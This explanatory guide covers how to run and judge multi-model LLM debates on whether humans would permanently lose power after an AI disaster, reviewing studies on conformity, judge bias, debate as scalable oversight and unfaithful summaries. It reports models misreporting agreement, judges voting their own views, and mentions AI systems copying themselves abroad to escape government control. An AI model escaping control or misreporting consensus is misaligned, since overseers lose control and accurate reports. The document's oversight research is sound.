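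A chance majority can also override the leaning. With βJ = 1.5 and the same slight preference for yes, a group that happens to start at m = −0.2 reaches −0.59 after five rounds and keeps moving towards no. Two runs of the same debate can therefore end close to consensus on opposite answers.

The equation describes large groups. With three debaters, the average can only be −1, −⅓, ⅓ or 1, and chance matters more, so the sharp change at βJ = 1 becomes gradual.

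Okawa tested the theory on choices with no right answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or deciding whether Jane or John should get a task. She made one option slightly more probable and varied the temperature. At low temperatures, even a weak leaning led to near-unanimity within a few rounds, but at high temperatures it usually didn't. The debaters saw only a list of the others' answers, with no reasons, so the results are good evidence of how models respond to votes but weaker evidence about debates with arguments.

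Two tests on more realistic tasks gave similar results. In the first, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano designed investment portfolios. In the second, six copies of GPT-3.5 judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At low temperatures, a shared bias emerged within one or two rounds, towards American investments in the first test and towards GPT-3.5's own answers in the second.

Mixing models weakened the effect. Okawa compared panels of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) with a panel containing one of each. As she varied the leaning, the same-model panels ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, and the mixed panel between −0.5 and 0.2. In her equation for mixed panels, each model has its own J and h, and the next average is the mean of their responses, so opposite leanings partly cancel out. If all the models have the same leaning and follow one another equally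 strongly, the equation is the same as before and mixing makes no difference.

Models from different developers share many of their errors, which limits how much mixing them can help on premise 5. If they all learned, from similar texts, that governments usually regain control after disasters, a mixed panel could turn that leaning into a consensus almost as easily as three copies of one model could. These models are also a generation or more behind current ones, so their values of J and h shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models.

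### Why positions hold in one study and converge in another

In Qian's debates, over 90% of final options matched the initial ones. In the twelve-round debates run by Batra and colleagues, 94 to 99% of panels that started divided ended unanimous. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things.

Out of 100 panels of three debaters, 90 might agree from the start and 10 might split two to one. If the lone debater gives way in all ten split panels, every panel ends up unanimous, but almost 97% of the 300 debaters have kept their original answer. Qian's percentages count all the debaters, including the many who probably agreed from the start.

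This can't be the full explanation, because disagreements in Qian's debates often lasted. In the sampled two-debater exchanges, after one debater leaned towards disagreement, the other did too in roughly 66 to 78% of cases, and the debaters almost never switched options.

The type of question probably isn't the main reason either. When Batra and colleagues compared debate with reflection on Qwen, unanimity rose most on moral trade-offs, by 37 points, and on public policy, by 34. Neither group of questions had an answer key, though one would expect answers to move less on matters of opinion than on questions with right answers.

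The models and the instructions are more likely causes. Qian's debaters were much newer and mostly larger, and they reasoned before every reply. Each answered a single message, with instructions not to change its position "merely because you were asked to report it". In the other study, the debaters read everyone's previous responses and had to state a final answer in each round. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference matters most.

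Seeing its own first answer may also make a debater less likely to change its position. When Qwen3.8-27B had read only the question and had to choose without reasoning, it gave a probability of 45.9% to the option it held in the debate. With its first answer in the prompt, it gave that option 93.0%. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Some of the increase may be justified, because the first answer contained reasoning, but it also fits the finding that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own.

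One way to check for this is to give the finished transcript to a fresh session of each model, without telling it which debater it was, and ask for a probability. If the debaters on premise 5 stay at 10% while the fresh sessions estimate 25%, the debaters may be defending their first answers rather than weighing what they have read.

*Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis by Pecher (2026), observes that small changes in set-up have produced very different results in this field. Pecher blames panels whose members are too similar and too cooperative. Qian's results on changes of mind give that explanation little support, since neither mixed panels nor forced opposition produced many more of them. Qian did not measure whether mixed or adversarial panels reach better answers.

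### How many rounds to run

More rounds generally add text without improving the answer. Kaesberg and colleagues had three copies of Llama 3 8B discuss multi-step reasoning questions for one to ten rounds before voting. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, except for a jump at ten, which may be noise because they ran each length only three times.

In the twelve-round experiment by Batra and colleagues, 70 to 90% of debating panels made no further changes after the first exchange. Between rounds 6 and 11, the debaters wrote about eight million tokens, but their answers barely changed. A third round didn't improve InfoDelphi's forecasts either. Extra rounds can also do harm. Wynn and colleagues found that debaters who had held on to a correct answer in the first round were more likely to abandon it in the second.

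Two rounds are a reasonable default for premise 5. The debaters can challenge each other's reasons in the first round and answer those challenges in the second. A longer debate makes more sense if new information enters, such as a document that one debater has not yet shared. Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools instead of relying on differences in their behaviour, but did not test this.

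The organiser should fix the number of rounds in advance. A rule that stops the debate as soon as everyone agrees makes agreement look more significant than it is. If the debaters' answers vary by chance, they will probably coincide in some round, and the rule ends the debate there. It also cuts discussion short. Kaesberg and colleagues found that debates that stopped at a required level of agreement lasted only 1.42 rounds on average.

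When these debaters could approve as many answers as they liked in the final vote, 59% of the debates ended without a decision, often because the debaters had approved everything. The organiser can avoid this by asking each debater for a single probability and taking the median.

### Warning signs in a transcript

Someone who has only the transcript can still look for signs of conformity. The clearest sign is a debater changing its answer without giving a new reason. Suppose a debater lowers its estimate for premise 5 from 30% to 10% and writes that the others "make compelling points". If it never names one of those points, or names one that it had already discussed in its first answer, it may simply have moved towards the majority. Even if it names a new point, that doesn't prove the point persuaded it.

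Following an objection through the later rounds is especially useful when a lone dissenter raised it and then gave way after the first exchange. For example, the dissenter may have argued that AI systems could copy themselves to other countries before any government reacted. If nobody answered this and the dissenter stopped mentioning it, the final agreement is not evidence that the objection was weak.

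It is also a bad sign when debaters appeal to who made a claim or how many of them agree with it. "Debater B has been reliable on such questions" and "two of us have reached the same conclusion" are not arguments about whether governments would regain control. Another bad sign is when a debater defends another debater's claim as its own earlier view, which may mean that the software mixed up the labels.

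Readers can also compare the tone of a transcript with the probabilities the debaters gave. Debaters may praise each other's arguments without changing their probabilities, or argue with hostility even though all three began at 5%. If the final answer is the first-round majority with one more vote, the original two-to-one split better summarizes what the models thought. If the last round repeats the first in different words, the debate could probably have stopped earlier.

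## Deciding which side argued better

When the prompts assign each debater a side, the debaters' final answers can't settle the question, so a judge, either a person or a model, has to read the transcript and pick a winner. Judging was the hardest part for t1mchee, who simulated a Cambridge Union debate before speaking in it. The motion was that AI should be allowed to make decisions about human life. In the first runs, the Opposition, which urged caution, won every time.

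The post about the project, which t1mchee wrote with a language model's help, gives the number of those runs as 15 in one place and 20 in another. Its figures are too imprecise to count as measurements, but it is still useful as a frank case study of how a judge can go wrong and how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked.

### Why the cautious side kept winning

The Proposition was the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin and two students. The Opposition was the AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, the MP Allison Gardner and the law professor Demetrius Floudas. For each speaker, the software retrieved a fresh selection of passages from their own material before every run, and GPT-4o wrote a profile of their style. OpenAI's o3 then wrote private notes and a speech of about 1,350 words. The sides took turns, each speaker could read all earlier speeches, and the Opposition always spoke last.

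At first, t1mchee asked o3 to act as the Union's audience and say who had won. The verdicts were confident and well written, but the explanations were mostly about which conclusion was safer. One was that "the Opposition's call for caution resonated more strongly". A debating judge should be able to give the win to a side it disagrees with. t1mchee concluded that the model was instead voting for its own opinion about AI, much as simulated debaters drift towards the leaning of the model that plays them.

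This is plausible, but two other explanations fit the same results. The judge may have favoured whoever spoke last, or it may have favoured the Opposition on any motion. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had six model judges decide 60 debates on subjects such as recall elections and carbon trading, none of them about AI. They designed the motions to be balanced and told the judges to leave out their own opinions, but the Opposition won 71.7% of the debates. The two sides wrote their speeches at the same time, but the judges' prompt listed the Proposition's first in every round, so the judges probably read the Opposition's last.

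Rewording the motion and changing the speaking order would distinguish between the three explanations. The table shows which side each kind of biased judge would favour.

| Motion | Last speaker | Judge favours caution | Judge favours the last speaker | Judge favours the Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be allowed to decide | Opposition | Cautious side | Cautious side | Cautious side |
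| AI should be allowed to decide | Proposition | Cautious side | Permissive side | Cautious side |
| AI should not be allowed to decide | Opposition | Cautious side | Permissive side | Permissive side |
| AI should not be allowed to decide | Proposition | Cautious side | Cautious side | Permissive side |

t1mchee ran only the arrangement in the first row, where all three biases produce the same winner. Even the full set of four would leave one ambiguity. If the cautious side won every time, the judge might favour caution, or the cautious case might really be better.

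### Did the repairs remove the bias?

t1mchee then rebuilt the judging. In the main new procedure, the software replaced the speakers' names and sides with "Team A" and "Team B", and three GPT-4o judges each picked a winner. The software swapped the two labels and three judges voted again, making six votes in all. The prompt gave 40% of the weight to engagement with the other side's arguments, 30% to the quality of the arguments, 20% to rebuttals and 10% to a coherent narrative. It also warned the judges not to treat caution as a virtue in itself and not to penalise bold positions.

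After these changes the Proposition could win, though it still lost most of the time. The post gives no win count. It went online before the real debate, so it doesn't compare the simulated results with the actual one.

Some of the fixes do less than they appear to. The judge could still tell from a speech whether the speaker wanted AI to make decisions about human life, although t1mchee writes that it no longer knew which side was which. Swapping the labels would expose a preference for "Team A", but not a preference for the last speaker, because the Opposition would still speak last.

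Hiding names is also a weak defence against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model. To support anonymous labels, t1mchee cites research by Wataoka and colleagues that traces this bias to a preference for text the judge finds easy to predict. But if the judge prefers the wording itself, removing the names won't change that. Self-preference was probably not a serious problem here, because o3 wrote the speeches for both sides.

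Other changes may have helped the Proposition directly. The warning about caution could lead a judge to favour boldness instead of staying neutral. The software also extracted the Proposition's definitions from the opening speech, along with any objections from the Opposition, and instructed later speakers to argue within that framework unless they openly contested it. In the 20-run version, it also wrote a coaching memo after every five runs for the two students, both on the Proposition side, listing which of their arguments had failed and what to try instead. The Opposition's speakers received no coaching. Any later Proposition wins could therefore have come from better speeches instead of fairer judging.

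There was also no independent standard for success. t1mchee, apparently one of the two students, found the first results suspicious and changed the judging until the Proposition could win. According to the post, the new system could recognise when the Proposition's arguments were stronger, but nobody had independently established when they were. The original judge was probably biased, given its explanations, but the post can't show whether the changes removed that bias, only reduced it or overcorrected.

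The organiser could test whether the judge responds to the arguments by giving it debates in which one side is known to be worse. For example, they could delete one side's best rebuttal from a finished transcript and ask for a new verdict. If the judge responds to the arguments, its verdicts should shift against the weakened side, and by about the same amount whichever side that is. If deleting an Opposition rebuttal changes nothing, but deleting a Proposition rebuttal makes the Proposition lose ten more debates out of a hundred, the judge is still giving the Opposition credit for something other than its arguments.

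### Counting claims instead of asking for a winner

t1mchee also tried a method in which no model names a winner. GPT-4o listed every claim and every rebuttal, and a short program added up points. A claim with a named source earned 3 points, an argument from principle 2, and a bare assertion 1, with an extra point for being specific. A rebuttal that addressed the logic of a claim and undermined it earned 2 points and halved the value of the claim. New claims in the last speech also counted for half, since nobody could answer them.

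At first, the model found the Opposition's rebuttals but recorded most of the Proposition's as new claims. t1mchee then told the model in its instructions that it was "doing it wrong" if it found ten or more rebuttals from one side and none from the other. This probably helped the model recognize real rebuttals, but it could also lead the model to invent some when only one side had answered the other.

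Counting points also favors the longer case. Suppose one side makes eight specific claims with named sources, worth 32 points. The other side makes three general arguments from principle, worth 6, and refutes four of the eight claims, which gains it 8 points and takes 8 from the first side. The first side still wins 24 to 14, even though it lost half its claims and rebutted none of the other side's arguments.

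The scoring weights are a particular problem for speculative questions. In a debate on Carlsmith's premise 5, that people would permanently lose power after a trillion-dollar AI disaster, a specific claim about how governments handled the 2008 financial crisis would earn 4 points. The argument that no past crisis involved an opponent able to plan would earn only 2 or 3, though it might be a good reason to ignore 2008 altogether. A named source also counts even if it doesn't support the claim.

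The scores for individual speeches had the opposite problem. Every speech received between 7.5 and 8.5 out of 10, so t1mchee had the model compare all six and score the best at least two points above the worst. This guarantees a ranking even if the speeches are equally good.

t1mchee's own conclusion is that models are better at annotating a debate than at judging it. That seems right for finding arguments that nobody answered, because a reader can check each entry in the list against the transcript. The total depends on weights that someone had to choose, and other reasonable weights could produce another winner.

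### Judges who can check what they are told

Judges look more reliable in controlled experiments, but in most of these the debaters had a text to quote from. The best-known is reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. One of the two answers was correct, so guessing would be right half the time. Model judges were right 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one. Human judges went from 60% to 88%.

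The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that really appeared in it. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but the effect reversed with a single adviser, because nobody was there to point out what the adviser had left out.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024, using only model judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate helped the judge, though judges that could read the article did better. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The models in both papers are long out of date, but this pattern has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on their ability. Debaters can give the judge information it doesn't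 have, and their opponents' replies make it harder to do so selectively.

Judges in those experiments had little reason to care which answer was right. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who did have a reason to care. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. They assessed claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Experts had already used journal articles to label each of the 121 claims true or false.

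In one version, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the judge could question them. In the other, a single copy acted as an adviser and defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and advisers all had relevant sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the debate or advice, over 448 sessions of each kind.

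| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Both groups gained about seven points from a debate, so strong prior beliefs did not stop the judges from learning from it. The single adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false answer to judges who had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges kept their correct answer.

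Debate's ten-point advantage over the adviser overstates its practical benefit, because few people would choose an adviser that is wrong half the time. Its seven-point gain over the judges' first answers is a fairer guide. Debate also left the judges overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231, only slightly better than if they had answered 50% every time. With a single adviser it was 0.335, considerably worse.

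Model judges did about as well as people. After reading a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time. When the prompt gave it a persona, consisting of the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, it was right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% if the debaters were also given those beliefs. Rahman and colleagues don't establish why the personas helped, and personas lowered accuracy for the small debaters that Ferreira and colleagues tested, so relying on them would be premature.

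GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges on 67.9% of the debates. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed on about 58% if their errors had been independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.24 between their errors, so by the formula for independent voices, one person and one model together are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. Two models with the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured would be equivalent to 1.4. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it is a reason to include a person among the judges.

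### What is lost without a source

These experiments had an answer key and a text that could settle disputes, and a debate on premise 5 has neither. Without the answer key, the researchers could not have known that a judge was right 70% of the time. With the text, if one debater says that a character in a story owned a ship, the other can quote the passage in which he rents it. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the refutation resting on something the judge can check.

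On premise 5, part of the argument still works this way. A debater might claim that governments regained control of the banks within two years of a crisis, and the opponent can produce a record showing otherwise. But no record covers the next step, from banks to AI systems that resist control, so the judge can only decide which side sounds more plausible. A model judge will rely on much the same training data as the debaters, and a human judge on their prior beliefs. The debate may still usefully remind the judge of a consideration they had overlooked, but the accuracies measured with stories and medical claims can't be used to estimate how often the verdict will be right.

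It helps to separate factual claims from analogies before anyone votes. The verdict is supported by evidence if the sources contradict the losing side's factual claims, but it is the judge's opinion of the analogy if both sides had their facts right and disagreed only over whether AI is like a bank.

### Why debaters can't judge themselves

The debaters know the arguments well, but their own estimates of who is winning may be unreliable. Prasad and Nguyen collected such estimates from ten models in the same 60 debates. After writing each of its three speeches, a model placed a private bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches.

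Half of debaters win, so accurate estimates of their own chances must average 50%, whatever each debater knows about its opponent. But the debaters became more confident after reading the case against them. By the end, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

The average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2 even when models debated copies of themselves and were told the opponent was equally capable, so an unfamiliar opponent wasn't the cause. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was 50%, the bets began at 50.0 and still rose to 57.1. Asking each model to think through how its opponent might win limited the rise more, to about 3 points, but the average still ended at 70.1.

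College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their own chances of winning at 65% on average. The models in the experiment date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Until someone repeats the test on them, a debater's statement that it has answered every objection should not count in the verdict. The probability for premise 5 should come from a fresh session with no side to defend, because a debater's bet on winning is not an estimate of whether the premise is true.

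The jury in these debates was unreliable as well. It consisted of two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek Chat. All six judges agreed in 23 of the 60 debates. In seven they split three to three, and their confidence scores decided the winner, so a reported win for the Opposition could be a unanimous decision or a tie-break. Some judges also gave different verdicts when asked about the same debate again.

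### Judging ideas that nobody has tested

Newer models have the same difficulty when there is no source to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the only standard was the opinion of experienced researchers. This makes the test unusually close to judging a debate on a speculative question, although the models read proposals rather than an exchange of arguments.

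Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of pairs. Nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on other tests.

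With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But general ability wasn't enough to make the other models judge research as these experts do.

The human figures need as much care as the model figures. The 77% applies to the clearest cases. Before discussion, and with less confident judgements included, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that both the people and the models had too little to base a judgement on, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might well raise agreement.

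Baig and colleagues also recorded why the researchers disagreed. In 28% of cases, someone had misread a proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered its question. Discussion can resolve these disagreements. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, or they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Two careful judges of a debate on premise 5 could disagree for this second set of reasons even after reading all of it, and a majority vote would hide their disagreement.

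An organiser can test for some of the models' mistakes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected, but that is only about three more pairs judged correctly. A debate judge could make a similar mistake by rewarding the side that repeats the motion's wording more closely.

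Other work suggests that models aren't always biased towards caution. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise unsound research plans, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals and expert reviewers' scores for them. According to its summary on Hugging Face, the models were persistently too optimistic. A warning against excessive caution, like the one in t1mchee's prompt, could make that optimism worse.

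Models are also poor at picking the best of their own ideas. *rTaste* (2026) had a model read a new paper and propose five cheap experiments, either as a single researcher or as a simulated team. It found no evidence that the experiment the model chose was better than the one it had written down first. On average, the team's proposals were not measurably better than the single researcher's. An organiser should therefore not treat a panel's choice of its own best argument as the result of the debate.

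### A judging procedure

Suppose one debater on premise 5 argues that people would lose power permanently, and another argues that governments would regain control. The steps below use several judges to decide which side argued better, and each step includes a sign that it has failed.

1. Write the judging prompt before reading any of the debates. The sign of failure is a prompt that changed after the organiser saw who was winning. If it has to change, the new version needs new debates.

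2. Choose judges from different developers, preferably ones whose models did not write the speeches, and include at least one person. If a judge and a debater do share a model, run the debate again with the debaters' sides exchanged. A judge that picks its own model's debater on both sides is showing self-preference.

3. Ask each judge for its own probability for premise 5 before it sees a transcript. If judges who start below 10% nearly always give the win to the side that expects recovery, and the others don't, the verdicts reflect who the judges were.

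4. Test the judges on altered transcripts. Remove one side's best rebuttal in some and the other side's in others. A judge whose verdicts and margins stay the same is not responding to the arguments.

5. Remove the debaters' names and any claims to have won, and hold both sides to the same length. To check for length bias, add a paragraph to one speech that only repeats earlier points. If that side now wins more often, the judge is rewarding length.

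6. Check the main factual claims against the sources and mark each one as supported, contradicted or impossible to check. The judges should see these marks. It is a bad sign if the winning side's case depends on a claim that the sources contradict, or if nearly everything that decided the debate was impossible to check.

7. Run the debate with each side speaking last, and with the motion worded both ways. If the debaters wrote at the same time, it is enough to print their speeches in both orders. When the winner depends on the order or the wording, the result is "undecided", even if one side has more votes in total.

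8. Ask each judge to name the exchange that decided the debate, explain it, and only then choose a winner or "no clear winner". An explanation that the risks of AI are too serious to ignore is an opinion about the motion. So is an explanation that relies on an argument neither side made.

9. Let human judges decide alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise. They should record how confident they are and why they still differ. If they differ because one expects AI systems to depend on a few data centres and the other doesn't, the organiser should report that assumption, since a further vote can't resolve it.

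10. Publish every vote, with its order, wording and margin. A reader who sees only "the recovery side won" can't tell a result of twelve votes to none from one of seven to five that reversed when the other side spoke last.

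## Writing the synthesis

The synthesis is the report that someone writes after the debate to explain what the debaters argued, which even a full record of the votes doesn't show. A verdict on premise 5 can fit in one line, such as "the recovery side won, seven votes to five", but a synthesis has to state each argument, name who made it, give the replies to it, and list what the debaters still disputed at the end. Many readers will never open the transcript, so a mistake in the synthesis can mislead them even if every earlier step was done carefully.

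One more model call usually produces the synthesis. According to Wunderlich, a reviewer model on AI Roundtable reads the whole transcript and writes a "Final Summary" of the key arguments, the points of agreement and what changed the models' minds. This takes little work, and the result reads well. But the model has to reduce thousands of words to a paragraph, and it is often prompted as if there were a conclusion to report. It can supply one by describing the positions vaguely enough to cover everybody, leaving out a debater who doesn't fit, or combining two arguments in a way that no debater did. It can also make claims broader than they were in the debate, as models do when they summarise source documents.

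### One headline and six answers

A record from Opper lets readers check a headline against the models' answers. In an open poll, a user asked six models which serious question they would put to an AI roundtable, which fun contest they would add, and which six of nine listed models they would invite. According to the headline, the roundtable "proposes debating the nature of AI consciousness", followed by a creative writing competition, and "All 6 models agreed".

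| Model | Serious question | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Does real intelligence require the felt experience of understanding? | Opening line of a novel |
| GLM 5.1 | Can AI understand anything, or only simulate understanding? | Invented person |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Should AI withhold the solution to a crisis so that people keep their sense of purpose? | 50-word story |
| Kimi K2.6 | Does superhuman intelligence arrive at shared moral truths? | Museum label for an absurd object |
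| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Which neglected project would do most for humanity's long-term future? | Haiku |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Should developers release powerful models openly or restrict them? | "What if" scenario |

The first half of the headline is wrong. Only two of the six questions come close to being about consciousness, and Sonnet wrote that its question was "not just 'are you conscious?'". The second half is right, since all six models proposed a writing contest with critiques and a vote. But the user had asked for the critiques and the vote, so the models chose only the writing, which is unsurprising for language models.

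The write-up overstated the models' agreement on the topic. Its Final Summary is better than the headline and contradicts it by listing several different topics, but it still omits Gemini's and Qwen's questions. It also describes the models as having "converged", although models in a poll never see one another's answers. The write-up understated the agreement on guests. The summary reports a near-unanimous choice of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, but all six models chose GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and five chose Grok. Four models picked exactly the same six guests, which is probably the most striking agreement in the record, but neither the headline nor the summary mentions it.

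In another Opper record, four models discussed whether they were really talking to one another. The headline is fair, because all four described an exchange that passes through the website instead of a live conversation. However, the summary is wrong to say that they "unanimously clarified" that the site relays their reasoning verbatim. The site may well do this, but only Claude Opus 4.7 used the word "verbatim", and it added "as far as any of us can verify".

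### How much summaries leave out or add

Two records are too few to show how common such errors are. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) has the closest measurement, from 90 simulated debates in a crisis committee with a fixed budget. Gemini 3 Flash wrote each synthesis, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the debate record supported each sentence. On average, the record supported 28.8% of the sentences after high-conflict debates and 18.3% after low-conflict ones.

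Those figures are alarming, but the set-up was harsh. The prompt pushed for a consensus and gave the writer no way to report that there wasn't one. A model also scored the output, its scores weren't compared with human judgements, and a strict checker may reject a reasonable inference or a linking sentence. Masłowski and Chudziak suggest that conventional summaries become unreliable when conflict is severe. But the first drafts in their study did worse when conflict was low, so conflict can't be the whole explanation.

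Sending the unsupported sentences back for up to three attempts raised the averages to 61.7% and 58.6%. If a synthesis still fell short of 95%, the software published a list of unresolved claims and conflicting sources instead. It did so for 75% of high-conflict debates and 60% of the others. In a survey of 33 people, two thirds found the ordinary synthesis more fluent and diplomatic. For a debate that had ended in deadlock, though, they trusted the list more (3.27 out of 5 versus 2.45).

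Summaries of human debates also leave out opposing arguments. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) mapped the arguments for and against each provision in two European Parliament debates and in summaries of them by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They scored each provision from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that support and opposition balance. In the summaries, provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5 in only 19 to 53% of cases. One provision, on continuing a programme to improve regulation, scored 0.47 in the debate and 0.89 in Haiku's summary, which included only one opposing argument.

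This test is strict about close contests, because a provision at exactly 0.5 fails if the summary moves it at all. Even when a change of up to 0.1 was allowed, the summaries passed for at most 52% of provisions. The exact percentages are uncertain because Haiku, which was right about 68% of the time on a related test, also did the mapping. An organiser who relied on a standard measure of similarity in meaning would have missed the lost opposition, because all four summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.84.

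The effect on minority views looks smaller when a summary covers many people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 study of 18 models, collected 1,000 opinions each on tariffs and on how AI changes life, and asked each person whether their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented the people who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap. The scores came from a small model trained on human ratings, and its correlation with those ratings was only about 0.48.

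In a panel of three, one dissenter is a third of the panel, and omitting one sentence from the synthesis can remove that debater's whole position.

### Statements that everyone can accept

The best-known attempt to write a statement for a divided group is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The study had 5,734 human participants, usually in groups of five. Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The software then used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

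Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, with instructions and a promised bonus but no professional experience. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, but not when people only read one another's opinions.

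The minority did fairly well by the researchers' measure, which compared each statement's position with those of the original opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36, which suggests that letting dissenters object to a draft is worthwhile. But the measure places a whole text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", so it can't show whether a particular argument survived.

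Acceptance is also different from accuracy. Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that high rankings don't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or were just given an acceptable wording. In reply to a related worry, Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. But their outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs can end up endorsing a false statement.

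*Habermas Machine*, an explanatory post on LessWrong, describes a discussion of compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. A mediator may help a group by inventing a compromise, but a synthesis is meant to report the debate, so including such a proposal would be an error unless the writer marked it as a new idea.

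In simulated debates, asking the debaters to approve the synthesis is a weak check, because models agree readily and one may approve a text that omits its best argument. It is more useful to ask each debater which of its claims the draft omits or misstates, and then verify the answer against the transcript.

The synthesis should also distinguish shared conclusions from shared reasons. Flechtner uses a measure from research on citizens' assemblies that compares how similarly two participants rate the considerations with how similarly they rank the policies. Two people can oppose each other on policy and still score well if they differ on the considerations to the same degree. Flechtner also reports that models that seem to diverge are often elaborating different parts of one position. Describing them as two opposing camps would be as misleading as inventing a consensus.

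### A claim table

Listing the claims before writing any prose is safer. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) built something similar into *ARGSBASE*, a website where a person deliberates with several models. A separate model keeps a running list of points of agreement, open questions, and claims with their supporting reasons. All 12 people in a trial found the summaries and the agreement list useful, but the trial didn't test whether the lists were correct.

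In an invented example for premise 5, A and B expect governments to regain control, and C is less sure. A0 is A's first answer, and A1 and A2 are its replies in rounds 1 and 2.

| Claim | Turn | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governments could shut down the few large data centres that the AI systems need | A0 | C1: the systems may no longer need large data centres | Disputed |
| 2. The systems could copy themselves to other countries before any government reacts | C0 | None | Never answered |
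| 3. Governments regained control of the banks after 2008, so they could do the same with AI | B0 | C1: the banks were not planning to resist | B withdrew it in B2 |
| 4. A trillion-dollar disaster would lead to a treaty limiting AI | B1 | C2: only if governments agree on the cause | A agreed in A2; C's condition is unanswered |

Suppose the final estimates of a permanent loss of control are 5% from A, 10% from B and 25% from C. A single model call might produce "The panel agreed that governments would probably regain control, while noting some technical challenges." That is true as far as it goes, but claim 2 has disappeared into "technical challenges". With the table, the writer can link each sentence to a turn:

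> All three debaters thought a permanent loss of control was unlikely, giving it probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25% (final ballots). A's case depends on the AI systems needing a few large data centres (A0), which C disputed (C1). C argued that the systems could copy themselves abroad before any government reacted (C0), and nobody answered this. B withdrew a comparison with the 2008 banking crisis (B2).

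Someone then has to check that each cited turn supports its sentence. If a model does this, it shouldn't be the one that wrote the text. When Masłowski and Chudziak used Gemini 3 Flash as both writer and checker, it approved unsupported compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average support score of only 0.30. A sentence that no turn supports should be cut or labelled, for example as "the writer's inference". The instructions should also allow "the debaters did not agree" as a complete conclusion.

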